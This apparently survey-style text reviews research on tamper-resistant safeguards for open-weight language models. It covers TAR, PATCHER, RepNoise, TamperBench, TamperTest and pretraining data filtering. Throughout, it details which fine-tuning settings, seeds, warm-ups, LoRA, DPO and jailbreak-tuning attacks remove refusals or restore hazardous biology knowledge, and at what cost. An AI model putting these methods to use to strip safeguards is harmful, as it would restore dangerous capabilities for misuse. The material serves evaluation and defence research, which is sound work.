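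The test used up to 26 attacks of 500 steps, with four optimizers, several learning-rate schedules, batches of 32 to 128 examples, and both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The table gives accuracy on the three parts of WMDP. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU questions from unrelated subjects, before any attack.

| Subject | No defence | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
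|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

The scores after attacks are averages. Tamirisa and colleagues report that resistance varied against LoRA and against some learning rates outside the simulated range.

When TAR held the hazardous score down, the attacked model usually lost general knowledge too. Attackers end up with a damaged model, and so do ordinary users whose data includes text on the blocked subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated data still worked. Two passes over economics texts raised the biology-defended model's economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its hazardous biology score rose by only two points.

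TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Here the simulated attackers trained on harmful answers, and the defender's loss was lower if the attacked copy still preferred a refusal. The test attacks made ten passes over 541 conversations, or about 170 steps in batches of 32. After these attacks, attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary model. Before the attacks, the TAR model had complied more often than the ordinary one (31.4% against 14.7%), and its conversation quality score had fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

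#### How one attack changed the result

An early version of TAR failed against an attacker who combined a phase of training on harmless text with a phase on biology. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a 64-step attack of this kind to the set of simulated attacks. This lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions from 58.7% to 29.7% after 500-step attacks of this type, and from 44.9% to 35.2% on average over all 26 attacks.

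The repair also worked against attacks about eight times longer than the simulated one, and it helped against other attacks. But the developers could make it only because they had found the weakness before release.

#### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper stated that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, and reported tests of up to 5,000. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 refers to hundreds of steps and assumes an attacker who trains for 500 steps.

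Between the two versions, another research group found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order in which the attacker presented the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to a software library that replaced their chosen random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks had used only orderings that also occurred in the simulated attacks. After correcting the error, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five orderings. The attacker's loss stayed high in all five runs for the first 500 steps, then began to differ between them.

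When the researchers varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, longer simulations kept the loss high for longer. They chose 64 steps as a compromise between this benefit and limiting compute, since TAR already needed eight A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

### Longer simulated attacks

Simulating a new attack for every update becomes unaffordable if each attack runs for hundreds of steps. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. It runs one long attack and stores the total change in the weights, $\delta = A_K(\theta) - \theta$, as an "attack vector". It then uses this vector for many updates, each of which lowers

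$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The model should give those answers both as released and after someone adds the attack vector to its weights. The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5, because training sometimes became unstable at 1 and left a model that wrote incoherent answers.

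PATCHER's standard run has 15 rounds, each with a 300-step simulated attack followed by 1,000 defence updates. The attacks take 4,500 steps in total, whereas simulating a new attack for each of the 15,000 updates would take 4.5 million. On the paper's hardware, PATCHER needed 2.25 hours and 44 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1 hour and 35 gigabytes for ordinary safety training.

A theorem in the paper gives a reason to simulate longer attacks. It assumes that the real attack uses the same data and learning rate as the simulated one and runs for $T_{\text{test}}$ steps, at least as many as the $T_{\text{train}}$ simulated steps. The relative error in the defender's gradient is then at most about

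$$\eta\,\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big),$$

where $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit the curvature of the attacker's and defender's losses, and $G$ limits the ratio of their gradients. Longer simulations shrink the second term. The first remains even when the lengths match, because it comes from the first-order approximation. With the experiments' learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 2,000 attack steps, it is $0.02\,M_-$, so it exceeds 100% whenever $M_-$ is above 50. The theorem concerns the quality of the defender's updates and gives no minimum number of steps for an attack.

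#### What the extra compute buys

In the standard test, the attacker trained every weight of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. A language model then judged the answers to three sets of harmful requests. PATCHER gave little protection when it simulated attacks of only 50 steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. Refreshing the attack vector every 200 updates instead of every 1,000 also helped, reducing the share of harmful answers on one set of requests from 18.2% to 8.8%.

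Training against 300 simulated attack steps protected the model against a longer attack of 2,000 steps. But that attack used batches of four, so it covered 8,000 examples, including repeats, which is a quarter of what TAR's 500-step attacks with batches of 64 covered. The paper also reports that the defence weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

Changes in the attacker's settings weakened it more. The table gives the average share of harmful answers over the three sets of requests.

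| Attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Learning rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| RMSProp optimizer | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| LoRA of rank 32, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| 1,000 steps of DPO, then 1,000 ordinary steps | 46.8% | 44.6% |

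DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, here to prefer a harmful answer to the model's own refusal. Attacking with DPO removed nearly all of PATCHER's advantage without a longer attack, and doubling the learning rate removed more than half of it. The simulated attacks had all used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, AdamW and the ordinary loss. The paper suggests adding more kinds of simulated attack in future work.

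Even the standard result depends on the choice of judge. With Qwen3-Max as judge, the figures were 20.9% for PATCHER and 51.1% for ordinary safety training, a reduction of about 60%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro judging the same attack, they were 16.9% and 21.6%, a reduction of about a quarter. With three other judges, the reduction was also about a quarter. Protection was also weaker on the largest model tested, Llama-3-8B, which gave harmful answers 46% of the time after the attack, compared with 77% without PATCHER.

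### From a failed attack to a guarantee

The failed attacks in these experiments don't establish the minimum compute, data or training steps that an untested attack would need. For example, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' 66-step attack on a TAR model used a learning rate within the range Tamirisa and colleagues tested, but trained the model on WMDP questions instead of biology texts.

Resistance to attacks longer than the simulated ones still shows that these defences do more than memorize the first few dozen steps of an attack. It supports a claim about similar attacks up to the tested budget. For TAR, a developer could claim that most of the 26 listed attacks failed within 500 steps, and attach the list. To claim more, the developer would have to run longer attacks or let someone else choose the attacks.

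## What longer and independently chosen attacks show

A successful attack sets an upper limit on the compute, data and training steps needed to remove a safeguard, because anyone can repeat it with the same resources. A failed attack shows only that one attack setup did not work with the resources it was given. If a developer claims that every successful attack on a model needs at least 5,000 steps, one success at step 400 refutes the claim, but even a hundred failed attacks would not prove it, because an untried attack might succeed in 20 steps.

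Testers also have to repeat each attack, since its outcome can depend on chance, such as the order of the training examples. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. At the 95% confidence level, three failures in three runs are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and five failures in five runs with a rate as high as 45%. An attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average to succeed, so an attack that works one time in five takes only about five times as much compute as a single run.

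The measured upper limit on a defence's resistance can only fall as more people try to break the defence. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. The best result in tests by outside researchers is several hundred steps.

### Rerunning the original attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the published RepNoise and TAR models, mostly with attacks that the original papers claimed the models could withstand. They compare a well-stated durability claim to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

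The original RepNoise tests used a fixed order for the training examples, so every repetition gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but at the two higher learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-chat after the same attack.

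They also repeated three 1,000-step attacks on TAR. The first version of the TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP-bio to about 45%, where guessing gives 25%. When they ran each attack with five random seeds, the best run of every attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to a software error in their own tests.

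Attacks on both defences also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced the custom training code with a widely used program from Hugging Face, and the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one. The two programs differed in details such as which tokens count towards the attacker's loss.

TAR's resistance depends heavily on the first few steps of an attack, when the gradients are extremely large and the loss jumps. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates break the model. To avoid this, they lengthened the learning rate warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and then let the rate decline instead of holding it constant. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy.

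LoRA attacks also largely defeated TAR, as the original paper had reported. But only 2 of that paper's 28 attacks used LoRA, so they had little effect on the average in its main table.

An attacker could weaken both defences without finding any harmful data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on the texts its developers had used as examples of knowledge to keep, and the model regained most of its accuracy on WMDP-bio. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. The defences had evidently left the information in the weights, so a guarantee that relied on harmful data being scarce would have been wrong for both.

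Qi and colleagues raised an early TAR model's score on WMDP-bio from about 25% to above 45% without further training. They put the questions in Llama 3's ordinary chat format instead of the standard format and took the answers from the model's full replies. A later version of the model did not have this weakness but was overly cautious about harmless biology questions. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) report in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that well-known attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against safeguarded open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

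Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both defences may still make attacks require more resources in some cases. They recommend that developers repeat every attack with several seeds and report the worst result.

### The same defences at other learning rates

Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR processed 32,000 to 64,000 examples per run. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues reached a similar accuracy with about 400 examples in the 66-step attack described earlier.

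The same experiment covered ten published defences, most of them unlearning methods, at five learning rates. Each attack trained every weight on 1,020 questions in batches of six, for at most three passes, or 510 steps. As in the SpecDef tests, a run stopped early if accuracy exceeded 60% or perplexity doubled. For four of the learning rates, the table gives the average number of steps over three runs, and ">510" means no run reached 60%.

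| Model | Accuracy before attack | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | >510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | >510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28% | >510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| GradDiff | 23% | >510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
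| TAR | 29% | >510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | 41% | – | – | >510 | 126 |

The averages of 300 for RR and 223 for GradDiff each include at least one run that had not reached 60% when it ended.

Most of these defences withstood 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but every defence built by changing a trained model gave way within 66 steps at the rate that broke it fastest. Testing only the lowest rate would therefore overstate their resistance. The model pretrained on filtered data lasted longest, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested it at only two rates because its unfiltered counterpart barely learns at lower ones.

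The fastest attacks on the other defended models took 2 to 7 times as many steps as the 10 needed for the undefended model. These multiples are rough. Judging by the step counts, the researchers checked accuracy only every ten steps, so the undefended model may have needed fewer than ten. That model also started much closer to the target. Because the attacker trained on questions from the same test, some of the gain may come from learning how to answer them. Twenty steps cover only 120 questions, which is too few to teach a model much biology.

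Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also trained the published RepNoise model to answer harmful requests, which it had been built to resist. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, about 10% of its answers were harmful when the attack ended after 2,597 steps. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the harmful share passed 60% after an average of 63 steps, or about 380 examples. The original RepNoise paper had reported an average harmfulness score of 0.12 after training on 10,000 examples at this higher rate. The share of harmful answers and the average score are different measures, but both come from similar automated classifiers.

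Changing the weights before training made RepNoise weaker still. To test whether the two defences could reinforce each other, the researchers used SpecDef to inflate some of the model's weight matrices, which leaves its outputs unchanged. The attack at $10^{-6}$ then passed 60% after an average of 23 steps, and no run ruined the model. An attacker could make the same change to the weights.

### How to read a cost curve

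Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and general capability at 21 points during each attack, because a single score at the end does not show when the safeguard failed. They plotted both measures against the number of answer tokens the attacker had trained on. Each plot, which they call a cost curve, also shows the undefended model under the same attack.

The idea of testing with longer attacks comes from research on misleading inputs for image classifiers, where Carlini and colleagues recommended in 2019 that testers plot an attack's success against its number of iterations and check that doubling the iterations doesn't increase success. They observed that few realistic attackers can run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

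The table shows an invented cost curve. Suppose an attacker needs harmfulness of at least 0.40 and capability of at least 0.55.

| Tokens trained on | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | Defended: harmfulness | Defended: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 30,000 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
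| 300,000 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The undefended model meets both the harmfulness and capability conditions at 30,000 tokens. The defended model is harmful enough at 300,000 tokens but has lost too much capability, and it doesn't meet both conditions until one million. A tester who stopped at 100,000 tokens would have concluded that the defence worked. The defence multiplier for this attack is about 33, or 10 without the capability condition.

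Plots like these usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a defence that multiplies the resources an attack needs by a constant factor shifts the harmfulness curve right by a fixed distance. If the defended and undefended curves meet at the end, the defence only delayed the attack. If the defended curve is still flat at the right-hand edge, that attack needs more resources than were tested, but a different attack may not. An attacker can also stop at any point, so a curve that rises and then falls should be judged at the point most useful to the attacker.

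### Four ways of anticipating an attack

Before running their tests, Zloczower and colleagues sorted the fifteen defences in their survey into four templates, based on how each defence represents the future attacker in its training loss. KT-IPA combines two of the templates.

| Template | What the defender trains for | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Robust region | The model stays safe after any change to its weights or activations up to a set size | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
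| Information removal | Activations on harmful text carry nothing useful for training | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | The model behaves as intended after a short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
| Coupling | Learning harmful answers damages general ability | SEAM, SDD |

For a robust region, the defender minimizes

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{c}}(\theta),$$

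where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model is both safe and useful, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{c}}$ is its loss on harmless tasks, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the defender prepares for.

Continued training can move the weights outside the protected region $\Delta$, run longer than the attack the defender simulated, or gradually separate harmful answers from the general abilities the defender tied to them. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that resistance would weaken as training continued. Their argument doesn't establish how soon this would happen, and their experiments measured harmfulness and capability, not whether the weights had left a protected region.

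Twelve of the fifteen defences try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, are meant to let the training proceed but ruin the model. CTRAP, for example, simulates one harmful training step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

### What continued training did to six defences

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four chat models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β). Each attack fine-tuned a model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful question-answer pairs for 3,375 steps, with a batch size of eight. They attacked each defended and undefended model at three peak learning rates ($10^{-5}$, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$), for a total of 72 attacks on defended models and 12 on undefended ones.

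The attacks were longer than many earlier tests, but they were cheap. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so a full run processed fewer than 14 million tokens. By the $6ND$ formula, training a model with 8 billion parameters on that many tokens takes at most $6.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs. That is about 33 minutes on one H100 at 34% utilization, which costs about $2 at $4 an hour.

StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored the usefulness of answers to 1,000 new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability was the average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four tests.

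In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful after the attack than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. This alone doesn't show that the defences failed, because the total of 72 includes even tiny increases, and the comparison is with the released model rather than with an undefended model that was also attacked.

The results on Llama-3.1 are stronger evidence. At the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference by the end of the attack. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model reached 0.528. Across all four models, harmfulness in most defended runs rose during the first pass over the data, within the same range of tokens as in the undefended runs, so the defences usually caused only a short delay.

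The table shows four runs on the other models at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine produced a model that was more harmful and more capable than the released one. The attack on CTRAP produced a very harmful model that had lost 13% of its capability. Whether that attack succeeded depends on how much capability the attacker needs.

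VAA on Qwen3 looks more like a successful defence. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell, and capability ended close to chance. An attacker would stop training earlier, but capability fell as harmfulness rose at every learning rate.

VAA on Zephyr is the one clear exception to the general pattern. The model's harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. VAA trains the model to stay safe when its weights change, and focuses more on the safety examples the model currently handles worst. The defense also made the model much less useful to ordinary users, lowering its capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether it would withstand a longer attack.

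Each run used a single random seed, a serious limitation given what Qi and colleagues found. Another seed could only have given the attacker a further chance against defences that appeared to fail, but it might have overturned the result for VAA on Zephyr.

All the attacks also used the same dataset and training objective. The tests covered none of the defences based on information removal. The researchers chose settings for four of the six defences partly with the same 600 questions, so the capability scores may make those defences look better than they are.

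### TamperBench and the search for the worst attack

Zloczower and colleagues used a simple attack and varied its length and learning rate. Hossain and colleagues searched over many kinds of attack and many settings. Their toolkit, TamperBench, standardizes the attacks, the search, and the measures of harm and capability so that results can be compared across models.

They ran nine attacks. Two train on harmless data, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six train on harmful data, and three of these are forms of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker combines harmful examples with prompts designed to get around refusals. The ninth alters the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing the weights. Of the 40 trials for each model and attack, they kept the most harmful one that stayed within their 10% limit on lost capability.

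All 21 models in the main test reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, although ordinary full fine-tuning and LoRA were nearly as effective on average.

Five of the 21 models were published, defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before any attack. CRL, which changes the model's representations of harmful requests, preserved general ability but lowered the worst score only from 0.88 to 0.87.

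Hossain and colleagues then built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed the average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On the Llama models, CTRL and T-Vaccine cut MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, roughly the level of guessing. Attacks still raised these models' average harmfulness to at least 0.70, but models this damaged would be little use to an attacker.

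Some of these defences did work against a small attack. The researchers limited a LoRA attack to 64 steps, made only 2% of its data harmful, and tuned each defence against it. Booster reduced the harmfulness of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR reduced that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, every score was at least 0.82. Attackers therefore need a somewhat stronger attack to overcome these defences, but the experiment doesn't show where between the two attack strengths the defences fail.

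The main results also omit the number of steps the worst attack took. They report only its harmfulness, so they refute claims of general resistance without showing how much training the attack needed. In a smaller experiment on larger models, LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, with 30 trials to find good settings, raised harmfulness to 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 0.86 for Qwen3-32B. An attacker who knows the right settings therefore needs no more than 64 distinct examples to reach these scores on these two models.

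TamperBench has so far tested only models trained to refuse, so its results say little about safeguards that keep knowledge out of the weights.

### TamperTest and a single score for the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, follow the model during the attack, as a cost curve does, but condense the result into one number. At step $t$, safety $S(t)$ is the share of WMDP-bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability $C(t)$ is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is

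$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

The standard test runs four attacks of 500 steps each and measures the model every 100 steps. Multiplying safety by usefulness prevents a safe but useless model from scoring well. The published scores lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack rather than totals.

Among eleven models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored highest at 0.358, and the TAR model lowest at 0.145. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during safety training, scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1. That difference is too small to count as evidence for the defence, since halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022. Each test also used only 100 questions, so the standard error is up to five percentage points.

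The integral can't be converted into a recovery time. Suppose two models both keep a capability of 0.6. One has a safety of 0.7 for the first half of the attack and 0.3 for the second, while the other stays at 0.5 throughout. Both score 0.30, although only the first resisted for half the attack. A model that never learned much biology can also score well without resisting training.

A fast recovery could also be over before TamperTest's first measurement. In the learning-rate sweep by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, RR and TAR passed 60% in fewer than 100 steps at rates close to the $2 \times 10^{-5}$ used in TamperTest, although the attacks trained on different data.

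The single learning rate may also explain TAR's low score. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. Its average capability was 0.144, so the attacked model was largely broken. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR makes the model safer by making it less useful. But Qi and colleagues used the same learning rate with a longer warm-up and recovered most of the TAR model's accuracy on WMDP-bio, so an unstable attack may partly explain the collapse in TamperTest.

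## What it costs to relearn knowledge filtered out of pretraining

In the comparison by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, the model that withstood the most training was the one whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. Deeb and Roger showed that when a safeguard only hides knowledge, training on a small sample of it can bring back the rest. But if the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to supply text that covers it and the compute to train the model on that text.

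The compute, data and training steps needed to relearn filtered knowledge depend on how much the model learned from the remaining text. A model trained on ordinary biology has already learned the vocabulary and standard laboratory methods, so the attacker only has to teach it what is missing. Filtering doesn't guarantee slow relearning, so researchers have to measure by experiment how much training it takes.

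### A filter for hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues used a filter with two stages. For the first, they had a language model extract key terms from the WMDP biology papers, then searched every pretraining document for those terms. About 92% of documents passed this check. The rest could go to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the language model.

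The stronger filter skips the classifier and removes every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. The weaker filter uses the classifier only in a final training phase of 50 billion tokens, where it roughly halves the number of documents removed. The filtered models repeated some of the remaining text to train on as many tokens as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in other subjects.

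O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence that fine-tunes a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations, and with circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training. They then attacked each model in four ways, two using full fine-tuning and two using LoRA, training for about 10,000 steps on the biology papers each time. The filtered models resisted best, and they report a more than tenfold advantage for filtering over existing defences applied to finished models.

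The difference was even clearer after fine-tuning on harmless text. Training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

### What the 10,000-step attack showed

O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that performance can improve after 300 million tokens of fine-tuning but remains well below the unfiltered model's. Maiwald and colleagues were therefore wrong to treat 305 million tokens as enough for full recovery. Full recovery with this attack would cost more than the $42 calculated earlier.

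The result does not set a minimum for the compute, data or training steps that other attacks would need. All four runs used the same learning rate, and the published curves show their average, which can hide the most successful run. In the much shorter attacks described earlier, filtered models scored above 60% on questions from WMDP-bio. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues sped up one of those attacks by rescaling the weights. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably draw out more knowledge than theirs did.

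The attacked models improved, and they started with general knowledge of biology that an attacker could build on. In a University of Oxford news item, co-author Stephen Casper made a stronger claim than this evidence supports, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

An attacker can also avoid training by giving the model the missing text along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

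Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, while a model needs little specific knowledge to write abusive text.

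### Filtering single tokens

If a page about hydroponic farming includes one sentence on foodborne illness, a filter that works on whole documents must either delete the page or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge while preserving the closely related subject of biology.

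To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and also marked neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the pretraining data.

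The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least some medical tokens. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical text in the training data.

Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filtering. Masking leaves a medical token in the text but excludes it from the loss, so the model doesn't train to predict it. Removal excludes the token from the loss too, but replaces it with a placeholder in the text. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering suppressed medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology. Starting the filter 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective.

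### Compute slowdown and the price of an attack

Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold compute slowdown was for token removal, while the slowdown for document filtering was about 30-fold. An example with invented numbers shows why neither figure gives the price of an attack.

| Model | Pretraining compute | Loss on medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Small, unfiltered | 1 unit | 3.0 |
| Large, unfiltered | 1,000 units | 2.0 |
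| Large, filtered | 1,000 units | 3.0 |

The slowdown is 1,000-fold because the large filtered model only matches the small unfiltered one, which took a thousandth of the compute. If an attacker then fine-tunes the large filtered model on medical text and its loss reaches 2.0 after 2 more units of compute, undoing the filter takes 0.2% of the compute used for pretraining. If it took 200 units, the slowdown would still be 1,000-fold, because the calculation uses only the losses before fine-tuning.

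Rathi and Radford trained models of different sizes on about the same number of tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. By that scaling, removing medical tokens left the 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with around 22 million parameters. Document filtering left it about as good as an unfiltered model with around 330 million.

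They measured resistance separately by fine-tuning each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. For comparison, they attacked a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on unwanted text towards a random direction.

| Defence, 1.8 billion parameters | Compute slowdown | Fine-tuning tokens, as a multiple of RMU |
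|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | about 30 | 1.5 |
| Token masking | – | 3 |
| Token removal | over 7,000 | 13 |

Replacing document filtering with token removal increased the slowdown more than 200-fold but increased the number of tokens an attacker needed only about ninefold. Before the attack, the RMU model had a much higher medical loss than the filtered models, but most of that gap disappeared within a few training steps. A model's deficit at release is therefore a poor guide to how hard that deficit is to remove.

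*DETER* repeats this test and reports how many tokens the attacker needed. For a model with 1.03 billion parameters, the attacker needed about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. Adding RMU to document filtering increased the number 1.3- to 1.5-fold across the four model sizes. Suppressing medicine throughout pretraining increased it far more, 3-fold in the smallest model and 20-fold in the largest.

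The 20-fold increase brings the total to only 2.09 million tokens. At the utilization and price assumed earlier, training on them takes about 38 seconds on one H100 and costs around 4 cents.

A model can't learn much medicine from so little text, since 100,000 tokens is about the length of one book. The attacked models probably improved partly by learning how medical papers are written, a benefit the unfiltered model doesn't get because it serves as the target without extra training on PubMed. In longer attacks on the two largest models in *DETER*, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, well after both had reached the target on PubMed text. The token counts are therefore useful for comparing defences, but they probably understate how much training it takes to restore medical knowledge.

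### Confining knowledge to weights that the developer deletes

A filter is only as accurate as its labels, and accurate labels are expensive to produce for a large collection of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces selective gradient masking (SGTM) to reduce the effect of labelling mistakes. The developer reserves a small group of weights for the unwanted subject. Examples labelled with that subject update only the reserved weights, and the developer sets those weights to zero before release.

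Unwanted examples that the labels miss can update any weight, but they mostly affect the reserved ones, which already respond most strongly to similar text. Shilov and colleagues tested this on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject. One model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens that lacked the right label. After they deleted its reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

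In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which 3.7% were biology. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They express the effect on each subject as a compute penalty, which is the percentage less compute an ordinary training run would need to do as well as the treated model.

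| Method | Penalty, biology | Penalty, related subjects | Penalty, general knowledge | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

The penalties for general knowledge are negative for the filters because they used the compute saved on biology to train on other subjects.

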